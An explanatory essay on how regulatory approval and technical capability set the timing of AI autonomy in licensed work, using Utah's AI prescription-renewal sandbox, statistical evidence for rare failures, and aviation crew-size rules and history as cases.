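# Will regulatory approval or capability set the pace of AI autonomy in licensed professions?

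## What a professional licence controls, and what a forecast must date

A professional licence is permission from a government, or a body acting for it, to do work that the law bars others from doing. Airline pilots, doctors, pharmacists, lawyers and many financial advisers need one. Software can now do parts of this work, and some companies have asked regulators to let it do so without a licensed person looking at every case. When that happens depends on when the software is good enough and when a regulator accepts that it is, and those dates can be years apart. Anyone forecasting either date needs to know what a licence controls, because a regulator would have to change that.

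### What a licence does

Laws usually reserve specific acts rather than a whole profession. A reserved act is a task that only a licensed person or firm may legally perform, and it is usually much narrower than the job that includes it. A doctor does plenty of explaining, phoning and note-taking that anyone could lawfully do, and some prescribing that almost nobody else may do. Under the U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", and may refill it only if the prescriber has authorised the refill. State law determines who counts as licensed.

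A regulator checks applicants before licensing them. An American doctor must earn an accredited degree, pass national board examinations and complete supervised training, according to *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a post from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Checks continue after licensing, through further education and periodic reassessment.

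A licence also gives the state, and an injured patient, someone to hold responsible. A medical board can fine a doctor, order retraining, or suspend or revoke the licence, and the doctor may also be liable in court. With software, it is much less clear who is responsible. Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot, had public terms of service stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed striking that clause, on the ground that the company was in effect exercising the clinical judgment for which doctors get sued.

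### A person, a product or a firm

A regulator can authorise a person to do a task, a product to be used for a purpose, or a firm to run an operation. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* allows the head of the Federal Aviation Administration to issue airman certificates to people, type certificates to aircraft designs, and air carrier operating certificates to airlines. An ordinary passenger flight needs all three. Autopilots have never needed airman certificates because they were approved as part of the aircraft.

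Permissions granted to products and firms suit software far better than those granted to individuals. Examinations work for people because a candidate who answers a few hundred questions well can probably handle thousands of others, but that inference is less reliable for a program. A human licence also covers one person working limited hours, whereas a single program can handle every case in a state at once, and its maker can replace it overnight with a new version under the same name. The threat of suspension has no deterrent effect on a program either. A firm, by contrast, has money, managers and insurance, and a product has a design that a regulator can test against a stated use.

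Product approval suits narrow tools better than general ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow and well-defined tasks, according to *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025). A general language model, however, has no single stated use. One company may have built it, another tuned it and a third added plug-ins, so it can be unclear which one the regulator should hold responsible. Bressman, Shachar and Stern therefore propose licensing such systems roughly as states license clinicians. In Penn LDI's summary of the plan, a system would pass "AI national board examinations", serve a supervised "residency" in accredited health systems, receive a defined scope of practice and rerun updated tests every year. Liability would move from the supervising clinician to the developer as the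 system's autonomy increased.

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a bill in Congress, would make software a "practitioner licensed by law" if a state statute authorises it to prescribe the drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the software. The software would get a legal title meant for people, but federal law would still test it as a product. Congress had not passed the bill when AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, copied the text in April 2025.

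That double requirement reflects how American authority over medicine is split. The FDA regulates drugs and devices but not the practice of medicine, as LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *The Clinician's Veto*, and it has so far cleared no software that prescribes autonomously. States license the practitioners. Software that prescribes is arguably both a device and a practitioner, so a forecast about it may have to cover two regulators that work differently. Utah has not yet chosen a long-term model. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, lists four candidates, including physician-style licensure.

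### Degrees of review

Autonomous use means software completes a reserved act without a licensed person checking each case, though people may audit samples or take cases the software refers to them. It is near one end of a scale, which is easiest to see with a single act. Suppose a patient with high blood pressure has run out of a drug a doctor prescribed last year and asks for more.

| Degree of review | What happens to the renewal | What a licensed clinician sees |
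|---|---|---|
| Advice | Software collects the history, flags interactions and suggests an answer; the clinician decides | Every case, as the decision-maker |
| Approval of each case | Software decides, but the pharmacy receives nothing until a clinician approves | Every case, before it takes effect |
| Sampled audit | Software sends the renewal straight to the pharmacy | A random share afterwards, plus referred cases |
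| No review | Software sends the renewal straight to the pharmacy | Nothing, unless someone complains |

Autonomous use begins at sampled audit, which is very different in practice from the row above it. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025, has physicians approve the renewals of the first 250 patients in advance, review those of the next 1,000 afterwards, and then check 5–10% of renewals each month. At 10,000 renewals a month, the last stage would cut physicians' reviews from 10,000 to between 500 and 1,000, plus any the software refers to them. Most of the saving in professional time and most of the regulatory difficulty come at that step.

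The middle stage of the Utah plan is hard to place on the scale. A physician reviews each renewal only after it has gone to the pharmacy, and the patient may have taken the first tablets by then. But a licensed person still checks each case, so this stage falls short of autonomous use. A forecaster who writes "without prior approval" but means "without review of each case" is asking about an earlier event than they intended.

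It is also unclear how thorough the check is. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that in ordinary primary care a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with limited attention to recent laboratory results, though it concedes that national data on the depth of these reviews are thin. Most states also let a pharmacist supply a continuation refill of a non-controlled drug when the prescriber cannot be reached. The office runs the pilot, so it has some reason to portray human review as poor, but it admits in the same memorandum that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and the software cannot. If its description is even roughly right, "approval of each case" covers everything from a careful second opinion to a click that takes a few seconds. The law may treat these alike, and a forecast about the law should then do the same, but a forecast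 of how many doctors' hours the software saves needs to distinguish them.

### The dates

The capability date is when software first performs the act in tests well enough to meet the evidence standard. The evidence standard is what a regulator requires an applicant to show, and the kind of test it requires, before it permits autonomous use. A high score on a medical examination therefore sets a capability date only if a regulator accepts that examination as proof. If the regulator raises its standard, the capability date moves later even though the software is the same.

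The permission date is when a regulator in a given jurisdiction first allows AI to perform that act autonomously. The permission lag is the time from the capability date to the permission date. The uptake lag is the time from the permission date to routine use. Measuring it requires a threshold for routine use, such as half of all eligible renewals.

Permission dates are often hard to read off a document. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, signed in October 2025, lets the software authorise prescription renewals. But in April 2026 a physician still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). By the definition, the permission date is when sampled audit begins, and signing the agreement is only a step towards it. The agreement is also a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator relaxes certain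 rules for a supervised trial of limited length. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Anyone forecasting "approval" has to say whether a sandbox counts.

The permission lag can also be negative. Utah's policy office wrote in May 2026 that nobody could yet say with confidence how safe AI renewals were in a real population, and that the pilot was partly meant to find out. A state that moved to sampled audit before it had that answer would be giving permission before safety had been proven. Any forecast built on these terms depends heavily on whether the lag is added to the capability date or the two processes run in parallel, with the slower one setting the date.

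"When will AI replace doctors?" has no checkable answer because it does not specify the act, the jurisdiction or the degree of review. The act matters because prescribers may accept AI autonomy for some tasks and not others. When LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American prescribers, recruited through email lists, 23.5% supported AI refills of low-risk drugs without clinician sign-off for patients who were not medically complex. Support was 14% for complex patients and about 5% or less for new prescriptions of any kind. Jurisdiction matters because permission granted in Utah does not apply to a patient in Ohio. A question that could be scored is whether, by the end of 2028, any US state will allow software to renew prescriptions for non-controlled drugs, outside a sandbox, with clinicians reviewing no more than a tenth of cases.

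### How many cases rule out a rare failure

Many of a regulator's questions before permitting autonomous use are about rare events, such as a prescription renewal that puts someone in hospital. A record without such events is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) urged surgeons to learn a shortcut that the statistician Hanley had published in 1983: if none of n patients suffered the event, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n.

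If each case fails independently with probability p, the chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The failure rate at which such a run has a one-in-twenty chance solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

A hundred renewals without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, and five hundred lower that bound to 0.6%. Doctronic's proposal to Utah, attached to the agreement, cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its system produced no clinical hallucinations, meaning invented medical content. That result is compatible with a hallucination rate of up to one in 167 consultations. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases without a failure.

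Utah's numbers look small by comparison. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a second company, Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, to agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Perfect agreement would put an upper bound on the disagreement rate of 1.2% in the first batch and 0.3% in the second. Tests of that size can catch a system that is often wrong, but they provide very little evidence about harm that occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

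Suppose doctors cause a certain harm once in 10,000 renewals and the regulator wants 95% confidence that the software is no worse. The software would then need to handle about 30,000 renewals without causing that harm. Software exactly as safe as the doctors would average three failures in that many cases and would pass only 5% of the time. Software ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time. A single failure does not permanently rule out approval, but it raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n after n cases, so meeting the same target takes some 47,000 cases. At 1,000 renewals a month, even 30,000 cases take two and a half years. Some of the permission lag in professions where harm is rare may simply be the time needed to collect enough cases.

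All of this rests on conditions that software strains. The cases must be independent, with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* notes in its statement of the rule. Doctors' mistakes are scattered across many doctors, but every copy of a program shares the same faults. If the software mishandles one particular pair of drugs, it may do so every time the pair comes up, and 30,000 clean renewals that included only ten such patients leave open a failure rate of about 26% among them. (At n = 10 the shortcut gives 30%, which is already a bit rough.)

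The software must also stay the same while the cases accumulate. Strictly, the count restarts at zero with each new version, so a developer who updates every few months may never reach 30,000 cases on any one version. Regulators can decide that the old record still applies after a small update, but they have to judge that from the update itself, not from the number of cases.

The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, it doubles to 6/n, and the number of cases needed rises from 30,000 to 60,000. An audit that reads 5% of renewals reaches 30,000 only after 600,000 have been issued. Patients and pharmacists will report some harms that the audit misses, but a patient whose kidneys slowly worsen on the wrong dose may never link the decline to the dose.

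Statisticians fairly object that the rule ignores everything known before the count began. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend a Bayesian calculation that combines the clean record with earlier information, and argue that deliberately conservative bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. When a drug with decades of safety data is renewed at an unchanged dose, the prior information is considerable and 30,000 cases may be more than anyone needs. But to use the Bayesian calculation, the company and the medical board have to agree on the prior, and where they distrust each other, the raw count may be the only evidence both will accept.

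## Aviation: what must be shown before an aircraft flies with fewer pilots

Airlines fly large aircraft with at least two pilots. To remove one, a manufacturer would have to satisfy regulators about the aircraft's systems and the remaining pilot's workload, and an airline would still need permission to fly with the smaller crew. In the United States, a separate rule covers each of these points, and complying with one does not exempt anyone from the others.

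### The rules for aircraft, crew and airline

Section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations covers the systems of large aircraft. The worse the consequences of a failure, the rarer it has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how to comply, gives a number for each level of severity.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest permitted rate, per flight hour |
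|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, or significantly more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or too much work for the crew to perform reliably | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The rule also bars designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

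Crew size affects this test in two ways. First, a failure's severity depends partly on how well the crew can cope with it. A fault that strains two pilots might overwhelm one, and it would then count as hazardous instead of major, which cuts its permitted rate a hundredfold. Second, the rule applies only to equipment, which would include software that took over a pilot's duties. Any catastrophic failure of that software would have to be as rare as one in a billion, a rate no pilot has to demonstrate.

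The minimum crew is the smallest flight crew with which a regulator certifies an aircraft type to fly. Section 25.1523 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Minimum flight crew* (2014), requires enough people to operate the aircraft safely, given each person's workload, how easily they can reach and work the controls, and the kind of flying involved. The code's *Appendix D to Part 25* (2011) lists the work to consider: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running and monitoring the engines and systems, and making command decisions.

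The manufacturer proposes a crew size and the FAA checks it. According to the FAA's *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993), guidance that grew out of a 1981 presidential task force, the usual method is to compare the new cockpit with one already proven in service. Test pilots, and preferably some ordinary airline pilots, fly the aircraft through bad weather, busy airspace and simulated failures, and rate how hard the work is. The ratings are coarse, and the certification team has to agree that properly trained pilots can do all the work required. The FAA warns that the comparison is less useful when automation significantly changes the pilots' duties. A one-pilot airliner would be an extreme case, since there is no earlier one to compare it with.

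The tests also cover pilot incapacitation. Where the operating rules require two pilots, the manufacturer has to show that the remaining crew can land safely if a pilot is totally incapacitated at any point in the flight. A one-pilot aircraft would have no remaining crew to do this. The certification rules don't forbid a one-pilot airliner outright, but the FAA wrote that it had been "reluctant" to approve one and cited the accident record. Between January 1980 and July 1989, pilots became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. On charter and similar flights, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all of them on flights with one pilot. These counts don't give a rate per flight, but they leave little doubt that having a second pilot greatly improves the chance of landing safely after the first is incapacitated.

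The operating rule in section 121.385 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Composition of flight crew* (2010), requires at least two pilots for airline service, whatever equipment the cockpit contains. An airline would need two even in an aircraft that the FAA had certified for one. The wording was the same in February 2026.

### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion

By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion flight hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it meets the catastrophic limit of less than one failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would take 750 years to log that many hours. The FAA may accept a calculated probability of up to three times the limit, but showing even that by counting failure-free hours would take the same fleet 250 years.

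Certification therefore rests on analysis. Engineers work out which combinations of smaller failures could cause a catastrophe, estimate how likely each failure is, and multiply the probabilities. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers and can fly safely on either. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. Testing the pair long enough to confirm that rate directly would be impossible, but showing that one computer fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes only about 300,000 hours without a failure, which a manufacturer can realistically collect.

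The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If 1% of a computer's failures have a cause that also stops the other computer, such as a shared power supply, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 10 million per hour, a hundred times over the limit. The FAA therefore tells applicants to look for common causes and for hidden failures that would go unnoticed until a second failure occurred. It generally considers a calculation alone insufficient, and when the effects of a failure are in doubt, it expects tests on the ground, in simulators or in flight.

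Software is a problem for this method because every copy of a program has the same faults. A second computer running the same program protects against a broken circuit but not against a design error. For complex systems, applicants therefore use development assurance, in which they write down what the system must do, check that those requirements are right, and verify that the finished product meets them. This gives the regulator confidence that the developers have found and fixed their errors, but it does not produce a failure rate.

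Software that learns from examples fits even worse. An algorithm sets millions of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a written requirement, so engineers cannot trace the program's behaviour back to a requirement or list all the ways it might fail. Even a perfect score on a million test images is evidence only about images like those in the test. Adding a separately trained second network may not provide redundancy, because two networks that learned from similar data may both misread the same unusual runway.

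One solution is to let a conventional program override the network. That works when a bad answer is easy to recognise, such as a command to fly too slowly. Decisions like where to divert with a sick passenger are much harder to check, because checking the answer takes about as much judgment as producing it. Regulators have started with the easier cases. European guidance from 2024 covered machine learning that assists a person or works alongside one, and left more autonomous systems for later. An FAA roadmap from the same year proposed gaining experience on lower-risk uses first, and treating networks that stop learning before installation differently from those that keep learning in service.

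### One pilot in the cruise

The most detailed recent evidence on smaller crews comes from Europe, where the rules have a similar structure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft, and a separate operating rule requires two pilots on every jet in commercial air transport. EASA has certified two small business jets, the Cessna Citation 525 and the Pilatus PC-24, for one pilot, but a company selling flights on them must still use two.

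Aircraft manufacturers approached EASA with two ideas for large aircraft. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other slept, for up to two and a half hours at a time. Long-haul airlines now carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turns, and eMCO was meant to reduce the number needed. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot would fly from take-off to landing. A licensed pilot would stay at the controls in both cases, so neither is autonomous use. Software would take over part of the second pilot's work, which is largely watching and checking the first.

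EASA required both proposals to reach an equivalent level of safety, meaning they must be at least as safe as two-pilot flights are today. It commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which completed its final reports in June 2025. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assesses the cruise proposal. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) examines the proposal covering the whole flight.

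In the larger of the study's two simulator experiments, held in Munich in September 2024, nine crews each faced two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator, making 18 runs (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*). In every run the captain left the cockpit as if to rest, and the co-pilot flew alone until the emergency began. Captains then had to wait 15 minutes, to allow for grogginess, before touching anything or joining in a decision.

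In one emergency, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. Most co-pilots coped, and their median rating for mental demand while alone was 3 out of 10. In the second, two hydraulic systems failed in succession, and three of the nine co-pilots rated mental demand at 8 or more.

Decisions were a bigger problem than workload. In eight of the 18 runs, the co-pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain to return and recover, and in four of those the crew changed the choice once the captain was back on duty. One co-pilot picked Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. A captain in another crew made the same mistake after coming back, so a second pilot might catch such errors but is no guarantee against them. Another co-pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because it set off a warning.

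The 15-minute rule also worked poorly. Five of the nine captains broke it in the medical emergency and six in the hydraulic one, and several pilots called a fixed wait unrealistic. Co-pilots also expected to hesitate before waking a captain over a possible false alarm, a pressure that a simulator can't reproduce. The experiment shows how a lone pilot can make mistakes, but it had no comparison runs with both pilots in the cockpit throughout, so it can't show how much more often a lone pilot makes them.

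The resting captains in Munich did not sleep. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, tested real sleep in an Airbus A320 simulator with five crews who had arrived at three in the morning. For three crews, an airport closure ended the rest period after 67 minutes, and an engine fire followed three minutes later. The other two crews had the full two and a half hours and faced the same fire 40 minutes after the rest ended.

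The interrupted crews dealt with the fire as quickly as the others. But one of their three resting pilots judged himself unfit to act when he woke, so his colleague had to complete the fire drill alone. The researchers had wanted ten crews, each flying both versions, but could not recruit them. With only three interrupted crews and two others, equal times are very weak evidence that being woken does no harm.

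### What the second pilot turns out to do

The final report on the cruise proposal combines these experiments with reviews of earlier research and a large survey of pilots. Much of the report concerns jobs that the second pilot does without being formally assigned them.

A second pilot can notice that the first is ill, and an aircraft with only one pilot would need another way to detect this. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 simulation in which crew members took 30 seconds to four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation. They found no single instrument that could measure every form of incapacitation. Cameras can track drooping eyelids, but perhaps not reliably through sunglasses, and pilots would probably refuse to wear electrodes. A flight attendant could check every 15 minutes, but a collapse at a random moment would then go unnoticed for seven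 or eight minutes on average, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

A resting pilot must also be available at once. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and fit a mask in that time. Toilet breaks are also a difficulty. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, and a lone pilot could not leave the seat for up to two and a half hours.

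A computer can take over cross-checks of predictable tasks, but the researchers identified no technology or procedure that could replace a second person's review of a judgment. They concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

That conclusion is weaker than a finding that the practice is dangerous. The researchers judged the proposal against existing cockpits because the manufacturers had not given them details of the new systems meant to make it safe. Those systems may work well, but the burden of proof is on the applicant, so missing evidence counts against the proposal just as bad results would. The study contains no evidence that the capability date for one pilot in the cruise had arrived by June 2025.

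The standard itself is also a problem, because nobody has measured how much safety the second pilot provides. Investigators seldom hear about an error that a colleague corrects before it causes an accident. In the study's survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. That figure probably includes plain tiredness, and it relies on the memories of about 4,000 people who chose to answer. A manufacturer that had to match the second pilot's performance would first have to agree with EASA on what that performance is.

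### Why one pilot is nearly as hard as none

The requirements for single-pilot flight are stricter still. If a lone pilot collapses just before touchdown, the aircraft has to detect it almost instantly and finish the landing. If it happens on take-off, the aircraft has to abort or complete the take-off, choose an airport, fly there and land. Rutten and colleagues conclude that an airliner with one pilot must be able to fly itself, with the pilot there mainly to make decisions when something unforeseen happens. Going from two pilots to one therefore requires most of the technical work needed to remove the last pilot.

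They also considered a pilot on the ground as a backup. Giving every flight its own ground pilot would save nothing compared with a crew of two. Sharing one among several flights could save money, but it would depend on a secure, reliable radio link and on a pilot who could suddenly take charge of an emergency after what may have been hours of boredom.

Regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because fewer people die if one crashes. Some small jets are already certified for one pilot on that basis, but applying the same practice to a large airliner would lower the safety standard.

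### What EASA asked for

EASA accepted the study's conclusion and said that it matched expectations. It first wants a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the crew's performance, alertness and incapacitation, and protects against security threats. EASA would consider a smaller crew only after these technologies had been shown to make normal two-pilot flights safer, and its rulemaking now concentrates on that. Gilbert points out in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that EASA had signalled the change in its safety plan of January 2025, five months before the reports came out. Forecasters who follow this topic would probably benefit from reading the plan each year.

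The order of these steps matters a lot for timing because each must wait for the one before. Manufacturers have to develop the new cockpit, get it certified, sell it and collect experience with two pilots aboard before the argument about removing one pilot can begin.

Two-pilot flights will also supply plenty of data on drowsiness but very little on sudden collapse. The single-pilot report cites a rate of 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours. At that rate, the same fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have one every five or six years. Even at one per million hours, it would have only four a year. By the 3/n rule, a monitoring system would have to detect about 300 collapses without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 1% of them. At four a year, that would take 75 years. The evidence will therefore have to come largely from simulated collapses, and much may depend on whether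 regulators accept those.

### Unions and manufacturers

Pilot unions oppose both ideas. The Air Line Pilots Association, a North American union, argues in *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck* that single-pilot flying would take away the chance to rest on long flights and could itself lead to incapacitation. It also cites the FAA's reluctance. After the European reports came out, the European Cockpit Association said the idea had stalled for the time being, according to the British magazine FLYER.

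Manufacturers base their case on the automation already in modern cockpits. An A350's autopilot flies nearly all of the cruise, and European rules already let one pilot nap at the controls for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. They argue that new systems and training could make longer rests safe. In a 2022 presentation cited in the single-pilot report, Airbus said its design aims included managing incapacitation and drowsiness, helping the pilot with system failures and allowing a safe toilet break. In tests, an Airbus A350 has also taxied, taken off and landed by itself while two pilots held their hands just over the controls.

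Both sides have money at stake, since the proposals are about how many pilots an airline must pay. The evidence so far favors the unions, though mainly because the manufacturers have not published theirs. The size of the saving is also unclear. Rutten and colleagues assumed that regulators would not change the limits on pilots' working hours, and therefore expected no economic benefit. Longer flights with two pilots would also require a change to those limits, so a forecast has to account for that approval too. Pilots in the A350 experiment worried about this change. If an airline planned a flight around the rest periods, waking a colleague early could mean abandoning the trip, so a tired co-pilot might delay doing it.

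The subject was sensitive enough to affect how the researchers worked. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Rouwhorst and Ferraiuolo, 2025) records that Airbus, Dassault, Embraer, the pilots' federations and the FAA joined the consultation group. It also records that EASA asked the project to stop promoting its website and decided that the project should not take part in public events.

### Aircraft outside the two-pilot rule

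The two-pilot rules apply to airlines and larger aircraft, and automation has gone further in the aircraft they don't cover. In the US, the charter version of *Composition of flight crew* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a second pilot on any aircraft with ten or more passenger seats. Aircraft with fewer seats can fly with one pilot under certain conditions, so a developer can try to automate that pilot's work without first removing a second pilot.

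Some small aircraft can already land themselves if the pilot becomes incapacitated. A passenger can start the system by pressing a button, or it engages automatically when it detects that the pilot can't fly. This is autonomous use by the definition used here, though only in an emergency.

Regulators can accept an emergency landing system on far less evidence than a replacement pilot would need, because the alternative is usually a crash. The manufacturer mainly has to show that the system won't take over from a healthy pilot. A system that landed safely 19 times out of 20 would save nearly everyone who used it when the pilot was unconscious and no one else could fly, but it would crash one flight in 20 if it handled every landing. A good record in emergencies would therefore be weak evidence for letting software land routine flights.

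China's aviation regulator has certified a small passenger aircraft, made by EHang, that flies with no pilot on board. The answer to "Will any regulator certify a pilotless passenger aircraft?" is therefore already yes. This certification is weak evidence about what regulators will allow for airliners, because the EHang aircraft carries far fewer people, which is one of the main reasons regulators give for treating small aircraft differently. A Chinese certificate also does not change the FAA's or EASA's operating rules.

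A cargo flight with nobody aboard endangers only people on the ground and in other aircraft, so it should be easier to justify than a passenger flight with no pilots. A freighter with one pilot doesn't have that advantage, and it has no cabin crew to check on the pilot. Section 121.385 makes no exception for cargo, so an airline flying large freighters under it needs two pilots, while a small freighter under the charter rules may need only one. If regulators do allow routine cargo flights without a pilot, they will probably start with small freighters.

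## Aviation: how long it took to drop the flight engineer and to approve automatic landing

American airlines once flew large aircraft with three people in the cockpit, and pilots everywhere landed by hand. Both practices took decades to change. Airlines needed much less time to get permission to fly twin-engine jets far from any airport. Licensed pilots stayed at the controls in all three cases, so none is an example of autonomous use. But each time, a regulator had to accept that equipment could replace an established safeguard.

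| Change | Capability date | Permission date | Routine use | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jets with two pilots and no engineer (US) | 1965 | 1965 | After 1980 | Union contracts and slow replacement of older aircraft |
| Automatic landing in fog (UK) | 1954 for the landing itself; about 1972 with protection against failures | 1972 | Mid-1970s, on one airline's fleet | Building backup systems, recording landings, equipping airports |
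| Twin-engine flights up to two hours from an airport (US) | Early 1980s | 1985 | By about 2000 | Collecting engine hours |

### The 80,000-pound rule

American rules required only one pilot until 1931. The Department of Commerce, which then regulated flying, proposed a copilot for every three-engine airliner in 1930 but backed down when airlines protested. An executive at Colonial Airways said his flights averaged about seven passengers, too few to pay for a bigger crew. A narrower rule took effect in October 1931 and applied mainly to aircraft that weighed at least 15,000 pounds or could carry at least 15 passengers. Airlines soon bought aircraft above that weight, and two pilots became standard. Nick Komons, the FAA's historian, gave this account in the agency's staff magazine, FAA World (1981).

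Pan American began carrying a mechanic in 1933 because its Latin American airfields had few people who could make repairs. After the Second World War, pilots wanted flight engineers on domestic flights too, pointing out that the two-engine DC-3 had 188 controls and instruments that needed attention, while the four-engine DC-6 had 445. The Lockheed Constellation had 629, but its flight engineer looked after 395 of them, leaving the pilots with 234.

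Fatal crashes in 1947 helped the pilots get the rule they wanted. President Truman appointed a board of inquiry, and on its recommendation the Civil Aeronautics Board, which wrote the safety rules at the time, held hearings. In April 1948 it required a flight engineer on every four-engine airliner with a maximum take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. According to FAA World, the lack of an engineer had not caused any of the crashes. Most of them involved the DC-4, which weighed 73,000 pounds and so was exempt. Komons thought the Civil Aeronautics Board was trying to relieve political pressure as well as improve safety. He may have been biased, since he worked for the agency that later repealed the rule, but it is hard to see another good reason for basing the rule on weight, because a heavy aircraft can have a simple cockpit.

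The DC-6 had no engineer's station, and it had legally carried passengers with two pilots for a year before the rule banned two-pilot operation. American Airlines asked for an exemption, arguing that an engineer would have nothing to do and would get in the way. The board refused. Because an engineer in the spare seat couldn't reach the controls he was supposed to take over from the pilots, the board argued that he would provide an extra pair of eyes. A forecaster who had treated the original permission as permanent would have been wrong within about a year.

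The rule also left open whether the engineer should be a pilot or a mechanic, and rival unions fought over the seat. In 1956 the Air Line Pilots Association adopted a policy that only pilots should occupy cockpit seats on jets. American Airlines and several others, which had promised the third seat to mechanics, avoided a strike by adding a third pilot as a fourth crew member. The extra pilot had no meaningful duties, and removing the position took nearly six years of labour disputes and a presidential commission.

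### From weight to workload

In April 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with the workload test it still uses. The date is in the Code of Federal Regulations' amendment record. Two manufacturers had already asked to certify the Douglas DC-9 and the British BAC One-Eleven jets for two pilots, and the FAA approved both that year.

Douglas sent the FAA photographs of a two-person cockpit in May 1963, and the agency's test crews took two and a half years to finish their evaluation. They approved the two-person crew when the tests were complete, so the permission lag was close to zero.

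That figure probably understates how much the old rule delayed two-pilot jets. The first big American jets, the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8, weighed more than 80,000 pounds and so needed a crew of three. Manufacturers had little reason to spend money proving that two people could fly such an aircraft safely while the law required a third. Regulation can therefore delay the test of a capability as well as its approval, and measuring only the time from successful test to approval misses the earlier delay.

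### Approved for two, flown by three

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 for two pilots in December 1967. United Airlines received its first one in February 1968 and flew the model with a crew of three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. The FAA's approval set a minimum crew size, but union contracts could require a larger crew.

The Air Line Pilots Association decided in 1966 that every new jet type should have three pilots. Federal arbitrators concluded that two pilots should eventually be enough for United's 737s, but that a third would improve safety while the aircraft was new. In 1970 they required three for the length of the next contract, and the decision influenced other airlines. In 1971 an arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to use two because its Hawaiian routes had light traffic and good weather.

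The third pilot on a 737 sat in the spare seat. An FAA inspector could claim that seat without notice, so the airline couldn't give its occupant any essential duties. According to the FAA's historian, Piedmont persuaded its pilots to give up the position in return for higher pay and shorter hours. A 21-month strike at Wien Air Alaska ended in 1979, when a presidential board got the pilots to accept a crew of two.

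The arbitrators' safety argument was reasonable in the first few years, when nobody had much experience with the aircraft. But by the late 1970s, other airlines had flown it with two-person crews for a decade. The third crew position seems to have lasted mainly because pilots wanted the jobs and had enough bargaining power to keep them.

### The 1981 task force

The dispute peaked over the DC-9-80, a longer version of the DC-9. Douglas applied for its certificate in August 1977, and the FAA approved it to fly with two pilots in August 1980. The Air Line Pilots Association picketed the White House and threatened a one-day national stoppage for 2 March 1981. The new Reagan administration promised an independent review, and the union's president agreed to accept the result. On 5 March, Reagan appointed a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general to conduct the review.

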